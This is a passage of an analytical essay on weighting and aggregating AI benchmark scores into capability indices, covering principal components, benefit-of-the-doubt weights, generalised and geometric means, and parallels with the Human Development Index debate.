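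Near-duplicate tests make the problem worse. Suppose an index has one test each of coding, mathematics and memory, and every pair correlates at 0.3. Principal component analysis gives each test a third of the total weight. Adding a second coding test that correlates at 0.9 with the first and at 0.3 with the others raises coding's share from 33% to 62%, with 31% for each coding test and 19% for each of the other two. An unweighted average of the four tests would give coding 50%. Principal component analysis gives it more because the two coding tests are so strongly correlated.

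Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) applied the method to the data behind its index. The analysis kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated each missing score from the five most similar cases. The first component captured about half of the variance, and all its weights were positive. Twelve benchmarks accounted for about 80% of the squared weights. Their weights ranged from 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, to 0.30 for the science test GPQA Diamond.

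FrontierMath Tier 4 was so hard in 2025 that most models scored close to zero, which gave its scores little chance to vary with those on the other tests. Few people would say it measures something less important than GPQA Diamond does. Five of the twelve benchmarks require models to write code and three are mathematics tests. Together these eight have 64% of the twelve benchmarks' weight, although nobody decided that coding and mathematics should make up that much of general capability.

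### Benefit of the doubt

Item response theory and principal components both reward agreement between tests. The benefit-of-the-doubt method instead gives each system its own weights, chosen to make it look as good as possible. Wong and colleagues trace it to Melyn and Moesen, who used it to compare countries' economic performance. For a system o with component scores xᵢₒ, the method solves this problem:

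maximise Σ wᵢxᵢₒ, subject to Σ wᵢxᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every system j, and every wᵢ ≥ 0

The weights don't have to add up to 1, because the cap on every system's score already limits them. Here is an example with three systems and two components.

| System | Coding | Memory | Equal average | Best weights (coding, memory) | Benefit of the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.11, 0 | 1.00 |
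| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.83, 0.83 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 1.04, 0.63 | 0.89 |

System A comes last on the equal average but ties for first here, because the method can give its poor memory score no weight. C can't reach 1, since B is better at both tasks and will beat it under any weights. A score below 1 means that no set of weights would put the system first, so a designer can rule it out without having to agree with anyone on how much each task matters.

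A perfect score is much less informative, because several models can get one, each with different weights. Among the three models compared earlier on finance, coding, legal work and tax, Claude Fable 5.2 would get a perfect score with all the weight on coding, Gemini 4 Neon with all the weight on tax, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with five sixths of the weight on coding and one sixth on tax.

In Wong and colleagues' token efficiency index of 39 organisations, the rank correlation between benefit of the doubt and equal weights was only 0.14. One organisation rose from 34th place to second because the method gave most of the weight to its efficient reuse of stored text. To limit the effect of extreme cases, Wong and colleagues also compared each organisation with 500 random samples of 15 peers and averaged the results. This raised the correlation with equal weights to 0.54, but 36 of the 39 organisations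 then scored above 90 out of 100, so the scores barely separate most of them.

A designer can also require each component to supply a minimum share of a system's score. In the example above, a minimum of 5% leaves system A with a perfect score, while a minimum of 25% cuts its score to 0.5, well below C's. By picking the minimum, the designer decides whether A comes first or last, which is the kind of choice the method was supposed to remove.

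### One axis or several

The Epoch index assumes that one axis is enough to summarize models' capabilities. The simplest evidence for this is that models rank similarly on different benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The index also predicts individual scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues report that it explains on average 71% of the variation in scores for benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% for those with more than 40.

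Some of this agreement comes from comparing models released years apart, which differ on almost any task. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that correlations are therefore higher for benchmarks whose results span many years. A buyer choosing between this month's models can't rely on a correlation that comes largely from such comparisons.

Krakauer found that one component explained 90% of the variance in his five core benchmarks, while Epoch AI found that one explained half in its own data. The two figures are compatible because Epoch AI's data include video, computer use and a factory-building game, which Krakauer's five tests leave out. A wider range of tests leaves more variance for other components to explain, so the first component's share depends on which tests are chosen. Even in Krakauer's data, the second component, which explained 7% of the variance, separated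 school mathematics and short programming problems from competition mathematics and graduate-level science.

In Epoch AI's analysis, the second component gave high positive weights to office tasks and computer use, and negative weights to video, visual physics and research mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component were all from Anthropic, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. The component was only slightly larger than expected from random data, so on its own it is weak evidence.

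Other results support the same conclusion. Ho and colleagues found that the formula underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and overestimated Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that the software advantage has lasted through most generations of Claude, although the gap in mathematics may be closing. A pattern that lasts for years across many models is unlikely to be due to chance.

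The researcher at Epoch AI who named this dimension "Claudiness" suggests two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives all the scores, so improving it raises them all. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Both would produce similar correlations, and the researcher considers Claudiness a little evidence for the contingent world. In that world, the choice of weights could matter much more once developers decide to specialise.

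Noise can complicate both readings. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Cartography* that leaderboard totals contain substantial measurement noise from unknown sources, which makes it hard to tell real differences in capability from effects of how the tests were run. They use more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard to separate the sources.

The case for several axes is much stronger when people take the same tests as models. Most people do almost perfectly on the ARC-AGI puzzles but close to chance on GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single axis can produce both orderings. The four-axis version of the Epoch index, published in September 2026, therefore gives each test-taker four abilities and each benchmark four loadings, which determine how much each ability counts towards the benchmark score. The test-takers include nine groups of people, ranging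 from average adults to committees of experts.

The developers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, or about six scores per test-taker. With so little data, repeated runs produced different sets of axes. The developers then assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill, and that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last. With both assumptions, all ten runs produced the same four axes, which they named fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question-answering. With three axes, the runs still split between two solutions.

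To test the result, they estimated how well each version would predict scores it hadn't seen. The four-axis version did far better than the single-axis one, by about 1,000 units of log predictive score, give or take 33. Adding the two assumptions to a four-axis version improved its score by only about 107 units. The gap between four axes and one is good evidence against putting people and machines on one axis, but it is less clear evidence about models alone, because the comparison included human scores that one axis was bound to predict badly.

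The axes are also less well established than their names suggest. The eight benchmarks that best define the legacy axis have no results for models released after mid-2024, so that axis may partly reflect when researchers stopped running old tests. A single axis is a good approximation for ranking models across several years, but a poor one for comparing models with people and a risky one for choosing between leading models with different strengths.

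### The supply of benchmarks

All three methods take the list of tests as given, and in a fitted index the list works much like a set of weights. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones would in effect double its weight, even with the same questions and answers. This is because the formula adds up the gaps for every benchmark and treats each benchmark as separate evidence.

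Epoch AI's list includes several closely related tests, such as ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and two versions of OSWorld, a test of computer use. It also includes old and corrected versions of FrontierMath, but when a model has scores on both, Epoch AI uses only the corrected one, which avoids counting that test twice. At least eight of the 59 entries are mathematics tests. None is obviously a test of hearing, which has a tenth of the weight in the AGI Score.

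Nobody at Epoch AI decided on these proportions. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, and it needs scores between 0 and 1, which excludes tests that produce Elo ratings. Within those limits, the list depends on what other researchers build. They have good reason to build tests that a computer can grade, such as mathematics problems with a known answer or code that either runs or fails. Ho and colleagues say their set was probably biased towards mathematics and reasoning. An ability that is expensive to test gets little weight, even if users value it highly.

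The effect is large enough to change which model comes first. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes versions of the index that keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope but estimate models' capabilities from one field only. GPT-6 Astra led the general index in September 2026 with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, according to *AI in math*, also from Epoch AI. On software engineering alone, Fable had 167 and Astra had 164. Suppose researchers published more software benchmarks and both models performed on them as they did on the existing ones. If the index is treated as a weighted average of implied capabilities, the two models would tie when the new tests had 40% of the weight. Fable would lead at any higher weight, even though neither model had changed.

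Ho and colleagues suggest two remedies. A designer can give more weight to the benchmarks that seem most reliable or relevant, which means choosing weights by hand. Or researchers could collect results for individual questions and fit the formula to those, so that splitting a benchmark would make no difference. A benchmark's influence would then depend on how many questions it has. MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, has about 16,000 questions, as many as 160 benchmarks with 100 questions each. Researchers would have to limit its weight to stop it from dominating the results for the models it can still distinguish.

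## Averages that limit how far strengths offset weaknesses

Changing an index's weights changes the rate at which one ability makes up for another. The aggregation rule determines whether that rate also changes as the weaker ability gets worse. In an arithmetic mean, the rate stays the same however weak that ability is, so adjusting the weights doesn't stop strengths from offsetting a severe weakness.

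### One formula for many averages

The generalised mean covers the range from complete compensation to none. For scores x₁ to xₙ and weights that add up to 1, it is

M = (w₁x₁^p + … + wₙxₙ^p)^(1/p)

When the exponent p is 1, M is the weighted arithmetic mean. When p is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals of the scores and takes the reciprocal of the result. At p = 0 the formula would divide by zero, but as p approaches 0, M approaches the geometric mean, x₁^w₁ × … × xₙ^wₙ, which the Human Development Index has used since 2010. This is because x^p is close to 1 + p ln x for small p, so the logarithm of M approaches w₁ ln x₁ + … + wₙ ln xₙ, the logarithm of the geometric mean. As p falls towards minus infinity, the smallest score's term dominates the sum and M approaches the minimum score. With p at −50, the term for a score of 20 is about 10³⁰ times the term for a score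 of 80.

For small changes, one point of ability i is worth this many points of ability j:

(wᵢ/wⱼ) × (xⱼ/xᵢ)^(1 − p)

The first factor depends on the weights and the second on the exponent. The table shows what happens when two abilities have equal weights and a system scores 80 on one and 20 on the other.

| p | Average | Result for 80 and 20 | Points of the stronger ability worth one point of the weaker |
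|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 50 | 1 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 40 | 4 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 32 | 16 |
| −∞ | Minimum | 20 | No number is enough |

A system that scores 50 on both abilities gets 50 under every rule, so only uneven profiles lose points as p falls.

Economists use the same formula to combine different kinds of work. The elasticity of substitution determines how spending shifts when a task becomes cheaper. It equals 1/(1 − p), where p is the exponent, so it is 1 for a geometric mean and 0.5 for a harmonic mean. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theory of how AI changes jobs, assumes a negative exponent for the whole economy, which implies an elasticity below 1.

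### Fourati's results

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applies the generalised mean to the AGI Score's ten domains. Fourati argues that an intelligence without memory or perception isn't general, however well it does at everything else.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| p = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 0 |
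| Average over p from −1 to 1 | 7 | 24 |

The 58 comes from an earlier version of the AGI Score paper. The current version gives GPT-5 a 57. Fourati prefers the last row because he thinks the strict rules reduce real but uneven progress to almost nothing, while the arithmetic mean hides failures. By the last row's measure, GPT-5 is about a quarter of the way to AGI instead of more than halfway.

Averaging over a range of exponents still requires choosing the range. On the current 57-point profile, GPT-5 averages about 45 for exponents between 0 and 1 and about 1 for exponents between −1 and 0, which gives 23 overall. Starting the range at −2 would give about 16. Fourati chose his range to penalise imbalance without reducing everything to zero, which is reasonable, but a range from 0 to 1 would also do that.

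### What replaces the zero

GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so its true geometric mean is zero. Fourati gets 16 because he replaces every zero with 0.000001, which he describes as a minimum detectable level of competence. His formula uses scores from 0 to 100, but the 16 is consistent only with scores from 0 to 1, where the same floor is a hundred times higher relative to the maximum score. This table recalculates the geometric means from the current domain scores.

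| Floor | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 on a scale of 0 to 100 | 0.04 | 10 |
| 0.000001 on a scale of 0 to 1 | 0.2 | 15 |
| 0.1% | 4 | 31 |
| 1% | 9 | 39 |
| 5% | 18 | 45 |

The test results are the same in every row. A floor of 1% also raises Fourati's average over the whole range of exponents from 23 to about 36.

The published scores are too coarse to show which floor is right. The AGI Score grades each domain in whole points out of ten, so domain scores move in steps of 10%. A model that remembered 4% of what it should would probably get the same grade as one that remembered nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues describe storage in current models as "near 0%". A floor of 5%, half of one grading step, is easier to defend than a floor of one in a million, and it would put GPT-5's geometric mean at 45.

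The floor also affects how much a small improvement seems worth. Fourati simulates a future model that scores 30% for storage and matches GPT-5 in everything else, and finds that a modest gain in the weakest ability greatly raises the result. On the 57-point profile, the geometric mean would rise from 15 to 54. But about three fifths of that rise comes from the first percentage point of storage, the part that depends on the floor.

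### Uneven profiles without a zero

The geometric mean is easier to assess when no score is zero. Fourati also tried his method on four models from 2025, using 17 benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first, with 67 on his averaged measure. But almost any rule would put it first, because it had the best score on 16 of the 17 benchmarks.

The choice of rule changes which model ranks second. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2 to 56.5) but a lower geometric mean (39.7 to 42.3). Most of the change comes from ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding things on a computer screen, where GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude scored 36.2%. Without that test, GPT-5.1 has the higher geometric mean, 46 to 43. The weakness matters to someone who wants a model to operate a computer, but someone who wants help with a proof could ignore it.

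A geometric mean can also exaggerate noise in very low scores. On MathArena Apex, a set of hard contest problems, Claude scored 1.6% and GPT-5.1 scored 1.0%. Because a geometric mean depends on ratios, this gap counts as much as one between 80% and 50%.

The result also depends on how finely the designer divides the abilities. Fourati recalculated each AGI Score domain as a geometric mean of its narrow abilities. GPT-5's score for reasoning fell from 70 to 19 because the model had scored zero for adaptation, which makes up a tenth of that domain's weight. Its scores for hearing, vision and speed fell almost to zero. He concludes that even 24 is an upper bound on GPT-5's general competence.

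One could instead conclude that a bottleneck rule becomes unreasonable when the list is long enough, since almost everyone would score zero on something. Rhythm has only a tenth of the weight in the hearing domain, but with Fourati's floor, a well-educated adult with no sense of rhythm but full marks for everything else in the domain would score 25 for hearing.

### The comparison with ARC-AGI-2

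Fourati supports his measure by pointing to its closeness to scores on hard reasoning tests. GPT-5's score of 24 on it is closer than 58 to the model's results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where one version scored about 18% and another about 10%. GPT-4's score of 7 is also close to its roughly 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult language problems.

These percentages have no common unit, so their closeness is weak evidence. A score on ARC-AGI-2 depends on how hard its designers made the puzzles, and easier ones would have raised GPT-5's score without making it more intelligent. Scores also depend on the formula used to calculate them. In ARC-AGI-3, a later test made up of games whose rules the player must discover, a model that takes ten times as many actions as a person to complete a level scores 1% for it, not 10%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained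 humans* explains that the formula squares the ratio to discourage brute force.

The puzzles also don't test memory storage, the main reason GPT-5's geometric mean is so low, because a model can solve them without remembering anything from earlier sessions. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 as tests of "passive fluid intelligence", which is closest to the AGI Score's reasoning domain, where GPT-5 scored 70.

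ARC-AGI-2 scores have since risen far above those in Fourati's comparison. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives GPT-5.6 Sol over 90% on ARC-AGI-2. With Fourati's floor, a system with full marks in nine domains and zero for storage would score only about 38 on his averaged measure. If these models still can't store memories, their scores on his measure must be far below their ARC-AGI-2 scores. Opus 5's score on his measure might be close to its ARC-AGI-3 score, but a match is easy to find when there are enough tests to choose from.

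Fourati compared two models, each with a different test. A better check would be to calculate both averages for many models and see which one predicts their success on long, varied jobs.

### Weights as exponents

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, builds a geometric mean into an index of ten axes, including planning, memory and economic output. The name refers to the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they can use. His index is

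C = (x₁^w₁ × … × x₁₀^w₁₀)^(1/W), where W = w₁ + … + w₁₀

Eight axes have a weight of 1, self-revision (a system's ability to improve itself without human help) has 1.5, and physical action has 0.5. Each score is raised to the power of its weight divided by 10, the sum of the weights, so a given percentage change in a score has the same percentage effect on the index wherever the score starts. Doubling the self-revision score, whether from 0.1 to 0.2 or from 0.4 to 0.8, multiplies the index by 2^0.15, a rise of 11%.

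Chojecki uses no floor, so a zero on any axis makes the whole index zero. Physical action has a third of the weight of self-revision, but a zero on either has the same effect, so whether a weight is above zero matters more than its size. For agents that are only software, Chojecki sets the weight of physical action to zero, which removes that axis from the product, because these agents would otherwise all score zero.

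His choice of scale makes zeros more common. By default, the bottom of each axis is a strong baseline, such as a well-tuned language model working alone, and he counts anything below it as zero. A system that matched expert teams on nine axes and only matched the baseline on the tenth would get an index of 0. The two lowest of his five main levels, fixed scripts and simple language-model agents, have zero self-revision by definition, so systems at both levels get the same index of 0.

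Chojecki avoids this problem by using separate minimum scores to assign levels. For example, his level for full AGI requires at least 0.85 for memory and 0.90 for planning, along with tests of whether the system keeps improving. A critic can dispute each threshold directly, which is harder to do with the penalty inside a geometric mean.

Thresholds also suit cases where no amount of strength should offset a failure. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* describes a law firm that wants to use AI for research but won't accept untraceable citations. A high score for quantitative work doesn't make up for such a citation. Even a geometric mean would let strengths partly offset this failure, since a system that scores 10% on one of ten abilities and 100% on the rest still gets 79%.

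### When one weakness limits the whole

A bottleneck rule is right when a single task needs every ability. Suppose a job has four independent steps, and the job fails if any step fails. A system that succeeds 90% of the time at each step completes 0.9⁴, or 66%, of jobs. A system that always succeeds at three steps but succeeds at the fourth only 60% of the time has the same arithmetic mean but completes only 60% of jobs. The product of the four success rates ranks systems in the same order as their geometric mean. If a job uses memory three times, the memory score appears three times in the product, so a weight can represent how often a job uses an ability.

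Economists call this the O-ring model, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) traces it to Michael Kremer's 1993 work and notes that researchers have recently applied such "weak-link" models to AI.

The minimum suits a production line, where the slowest stage limits output. But it is a fragile way to combine test scores, because one bad measurement can determine the result. If a system's true score is 50 on all ten abilities and each test has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the lowest measured score will be about 42 on average. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), which rates companies' and industries' opportunities to use AI, uses the equivalent of p = −5 for this reason. The weakest score still has most of the influence, but an error in it changes the result less.

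Research on economic growth supports a bottleneck rule for the economy as a whole. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises several models in which tasks that are hard to improve hold back growth even after AI has automated many others. In one of them, by Jones and Tonetti, the slow part is human labour. But people still do the tasks that AI can't, so an AI score of zero doesn't mean the task goes undone. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) defines a task as a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only if the amount of work on that task, or the value of a little more of it, also grows without limit. This definition concerns the total work on the task, so putting an AI system's unaided score into the formula would exaggerate the bottleneck wherever people or other software can help.

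### When something else can fill the gap

GPT-5 scored zero for storage but got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, which suggests that a lack of storage doesn't limit everything. Those tests fit into a single session, so a model can keep everything it needs in its context window, the text it can work with at one time. Storage matters more for a project that lasts for weeks.

Developers use long context windows in place of long-term memory, and search tools in place of reliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create a brittle illusion of generality, because long contexts take a lot of compute and don't scale to work that builds on weeks of experience. They are right to score the model without such help if the question is whether the model itself has a human range of abilities, but a buyer who will use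 it with the tools should score the combination.

Results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a model's score can depend on the software around it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI reported 38.3% when it kept the reasoning and summarised older text instead of cutting it off. Together the two changes raised the score nearly fivefold, but OpenAI made them at once, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The loss of earlier reasoning was a bottleneck that ordinary software relieved. ARC Prize's current standard setup lets a model carry forward notes it selects, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in that setup.

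Outside help can also work on fewer tasks than it appears to. In tests with Duke University that The Decoder describes, Claude Opus 4.6 used supporting software written by people and scored 97.1% on a familiar game but 0% on an unfamiliar one, so the software made up for the model's weakness on only one of the two. Before counting a tool as a substitute for an ability, an evaluator should test the model and tool together on tasks that the tool's designers haven't seen.

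Many jobs need only some of the abilities in an index, so a designer could apply a bottleneck rule within each kind of task and an arithmetic mean across tasks. Suppose that 30% of a company's work needs long-term memory storage, and a system scores 0 in that domain and 100 in the other nine. Its arithmetic mean is 90 and its geometric mean is 0, but it could do 70% of the work. If a database of notes let it complete half of the remaining tasks, it could do 85%. The company would need to know which abilities each task requires to calculate these percentages, but it could check them by giving the system a sample of the work.

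## Lessons from the Human Development Index and other social indices

Economists argued about how to weight and average the components of country rankings long before anyone ranked AI systems. Much of the argument has been about the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990. The economist Mahbub ul Haq led its creation with Amartya Sen and others, because they were dissatisfied with income per person as the standard measure of development. The index has always given health, education and income equal weights, but in 2010 UNDP changed how it averages them. Critics have objected to both the equal weights and the new averaging method. They could work out what each implied because the components are in familiar units such as years and dollars.

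### A third each

The HDI measures health by life expectancy at birth and income by gross national income per person, adjusted for local prices. It measures education by adults' average years of schooling and the years of schooling that a child starting school can expect. UNDP converts each figure to a score between 0 and 1 by placing it between a fixed minimum and maximum, which it calls goalposts. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) use Benin as an example.

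| Measure | Minimum | Maximum | Benin, 2023 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 20 | 85 | 60.8 | 0.628 |
| Expected years of schooling | 0 | 18 | 10.4 | 0.578 |
| Mean years of schooling | 0 | 15 | 3.2 | 0.213 |
| Income per person | $100 | $75,000 | $3,806 | 0.550 |

For income, UNDP uses logarithms of the figure and its goalposts, because an extra dollar does more for a poor country than for a rich one. It averages the two schooling scores to get 0.396 for education. The HDI is then the geometric mean of the three dimensions:

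(0.628 × 0.396 × 0.550)^(1/3) = 0.515

UNDP's *Frequently Asked Questions* bases the HDI's equal weights on "the normative assumption that all human beings value the three dimensions equally". This is a claim about what people value, and a survey could show that it is false. Tofallis, of the University of Hertfordshire, calls equal weights the "agnostic" option, but UNDP's reason for using them isn't agnostic. UNDP adds that well-chosen goalposts give the three scores more similar ranges, which helps keep their effective weights close to their nominal ones.

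UNDP has changed the index's measures more readily than its weights. Until 2010, the education score included adult literacy. Klugman, who directed the UNDP office that produces the index, and Kovacevic, who was its head of statistics, explain in *Measuring Wellbeing* (2011) that almost half of countries had by then passed 95%, so literacy rates no longer distinguished them. UNDP switched to a harder measure, mean years of schooling, just as AI evaluators replace saturated benchmarks with harder ones.

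### Do other methods also give a third each?

Several researchers have compared UNDP's weights with weights derived by principal component analysis, which gives high weights to components that correlate strongly with the others. UNDP cites one of them, Noorbakhsh (1998), as statistical support. In *On weighting the components of the Human Development Index* (2011), Nguefack-Tsague, Klasen and Zucchini applied the method to the correlations between the three dimension scores. They treated human development as a hidden quantity that each score measures imperfectly, and found "practically the same weights" as UNDP's.

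This agreement is weaker support than it looks. If three components are equally correlated with each other, principal component analysis gives each a weight of exactly one third, whether the correlation is 0.9 or 0.3. Even if the three correlations are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, the weights are 35%, 34% and 31%. Near-equal weights therefore show only that no dimension is much less correlated with the other two. The method bases weights on how the data vary, not on how much each dimension matters (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026, *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index*).

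Chowdhury and Squire (2006) used an electronic survey to ask researchers from 60 countries directly how important each part of the HDI is. The researchers' views were consistent with equal weights, which surprised Chowdhury and Squire because so many people had criticised those weights. The survey is better evidence for UNDP's assumption because it concerns what people value. But researchers aren't "all human beings", and many had probably used the HDI for years, which may have made equal weights seem natural. *A Simple Approach to Specifying the Weights of the HDI Index* instead derives weights from a welfare function, a formula for how well off people are, and concludes that equal weights give life expectancy much too little weight.

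High correlations between components can also make an index redundant. McGillivray (1991) argued that the HDI correlated so closely with its own components, including income, that it added little to what they already showed. Kovacevic (2010), in *Review of HDI Critiques and Potential Improvements*, lists the high correlation between components among the main criticisms made of the index in its first twenty years. The table shows why this redundancy is awkward for anyone who defends equal weights on the ground that other weights would give the same ranking. The table assumes that the three dimensions are standardised and equally correlated.

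| Correlation between dimensions | Equal weights compared with 50%, 25%, 25% | Equal weights compared with one dimension alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.58 |

When the dimensions correlate at 0.9, the weights hardly matter, but income alone would be almost as informative as the whole index. Weak correlations make the index much more informative than any one dimension, but they also mean the weights need to be justified. An author therefore can't defend the weights by citing high correlations and also present the index as a broad measure that no single test could replace.

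UNDP's best answer to McGillivray is to point to the exceptions. In its 2019 figures, Equatorial Guinea ranked 88th for income per person but 145th on the HDI, almost level with Zambia, which had less than a quarter of its income. Klugman and Kovacevic report that 55 of the 169 countries in the 2010 HDI ranked at least five places lower on it than they did for income, and 74 ranked at least five places higher. Five places isn't far in a list of that length, but the exceptions are the useful part for a government asking why its people die younger than those in equally rich countries.

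### From adding to multiplying

Until 2010 the HDI was an arithmetic mean. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 had the same HDI, 0.70, as one with 0.7 in all three dimensions. Under the geometric mean used since, the balanced country stays at 0.70 and the uneven one falls to 0.62. For the uneven country, a gain of 0.01 in its weak dimension now counts as much as a gain of 0.03 in either of the others.

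The formula changed because an arithmetic mean gives a dimension the same priority however badly a country is doing in it. In *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, Rodríguez, who was head of research at the UNDP office, gives the example of a country that has just had an HIV epidemic. The country should put more emphasis on health than before, but under the old formula a given gain in health counted for no more than it had before the epidemic.

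Klugman and Kovacevic, drawing on a longer defence by Klugman, Rodríguez and Choi, argue that people can partly make up for a weakness in one dimension with strength in another. Someone with a disability that makes communication hard will manage better with more education or with money for equipment. But schooling is of little use to someone who is starving. Klugman and Kovacevic treat the geometric mean as a compromise between these two cases.

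They also give a technical reason for the geometric mean. Doubling every country's health score would double the effect of health in an arithmetic mean, but in a geometric mean it multiplies every country's HDI by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. Moving the zero point of the health scale can still change the ranking, and a country at the minimum on any dimension gets an HDI of zero. Klugman and Kovacevic therefore want each minimum to be a subsistence level, below which a society couldn't survive.

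In 2010 UNDP also used a geometric mean to combine the two schooling measures. It has since switched to an arithmetic mean, because many developing countries have adults with little schooling but are eager to get all their children into school. A geometric mean within education would lower Benin's HDI from 0.515 to about 0.495, while an arithmetic mean across the three dimensions would raise it only to 0.525. The choice of mean within a dimension can therefore affect a country's score more than the choice across dimensions, which gets more attention.

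Switching from the additive to the multiplicative formula had little effect on the overall ranking, and the rank correlation between the two versions is about 0.999. The economists William Easterly and Laura Freschi complained that the new formula made Africa look worse, and Rodríguez replied that it lowered sub-Saharan Africa's HDI from 64.1% to 62.3% of the world average. The more damaging criticism concerned what the formula implied within a single country.

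### The price of a year of life

Martin Ravallion, who then directed the World Bank's research group on development, asked how much extra income would make up for a loss of one year of life expectancy, keeping a country's HDI the same. For small changes, the answer follows from the formula. If L is life expectancy and y is income per person, one more year raises the logarithm of the health score by 1/(L − L₀), where L₀ is the minimum life expectancy. One more dollar raises the logarithm of the income score by 1/(y × ln(y/y₀)), where y₀ is the minimum income. Dividing the first by the second gives the value of a year in dollars:

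y × ln(y/y₀) ÷ (L − L₀)

The equal weights, the maximum goalposts and the education score all cancel out. In 2010 the minimum goalposts were 20 years and $163. The table's values for the two poorest countries come from *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011), and its value for Qatar comes from *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (Ravallion, 2010). The last column shows roughly what an arithmetic mean would imply with the same goalposts.

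| Country | Value of a year of life in the 2010 HDI | With an arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | $0.51 | $18 |
| Liberia | $5.51 | $33 |
| Qatar | $8,800 | $8,200 |

Zimbabwe's HDI would have risen if its government had adopted a policy that raised average income by 52 cents a year and cut life expectancy by a year. Ravallion found that the HDI's change to a geometric mean had lowered the value of a year of life in the index for all but eight of the 169 countries. He calculated that this value was over 17,000 times as high in the richest country as in the poorest.

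Two features of the formula produce that ratio. Because the HDI uses the logarithm of income, even an arithmetic mean would value a year of life at a fixed share of income, about 10% with these goalposts. Average income was 460 times as high in the richest country as in the poorest, so the value of a year would be 460 times as high too. The geometric mean multiplies that gap by another 37, mostly because of the minimum income in the formula. Zimbabwe's income per person was about $176, only $13 above the minimum, so its income score was close to zero and a few cents more made a large proportional difference to it. With today's minimum of $100, the same data would value a year of life in Zimbabwe at about $3.70, seven times as much. Fourati's average of AI abilities was sensitive to its floor for the same reason.

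The current formula gives less extreme values for most countries but still some strange ones. In Benin, a year of life expectancy is worth about $340, or 9% of average income. An extra year of schooling for the average adult is worth about $1,170, enough to offset the loss of more than three years of life expectancy. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, found that the index valued schooling at many times its economic return. UNDP now ignores income above $75,000, so in the nine countries that had passed that level in 2023, no amount of extra income could make up for a shorter life.

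Stating that each dimension has a weight of a third reveals none of this. The researchers whom Chowdhury and Squire surveyed could support equal weights and still reject valuing a year of life at 51 cents, because a question about importance includes neither the goalposts nor the price.

### UNDP's reply

Rodríguez denied that the index puts a value on life. He wrote that the HDI measures capabilities, not welfare. "Capabilities" is Sen's term for people's real opportunities to live in different worthwhile ways. Income adds a lot to those opportunities when people lack food and shelter, and almost nothing once they are rich. On this reading, a ratio of 17,000 to 1 compares how much income and health contribute to opportunity in different places. He also complained that the critics were judging the method by its results and had offered no principles to replace UNDP's.

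This explains why the index values a year of life at so many dollars in Qatar, where extra dollars add little, but it doesn't justify the low figure for Zimbabwe. Interpreted as a measure of capabilities, the 2010 formula implied that an extra 52 cents of annual income would widen a Zimbabwean's opportunities more than an extra year of life would. Ravallion answered that UNDP couldn't call the trade-offs irrelevant while defending the geometric mean, because how far one dimension can substitute for another is a question about trade-offs.

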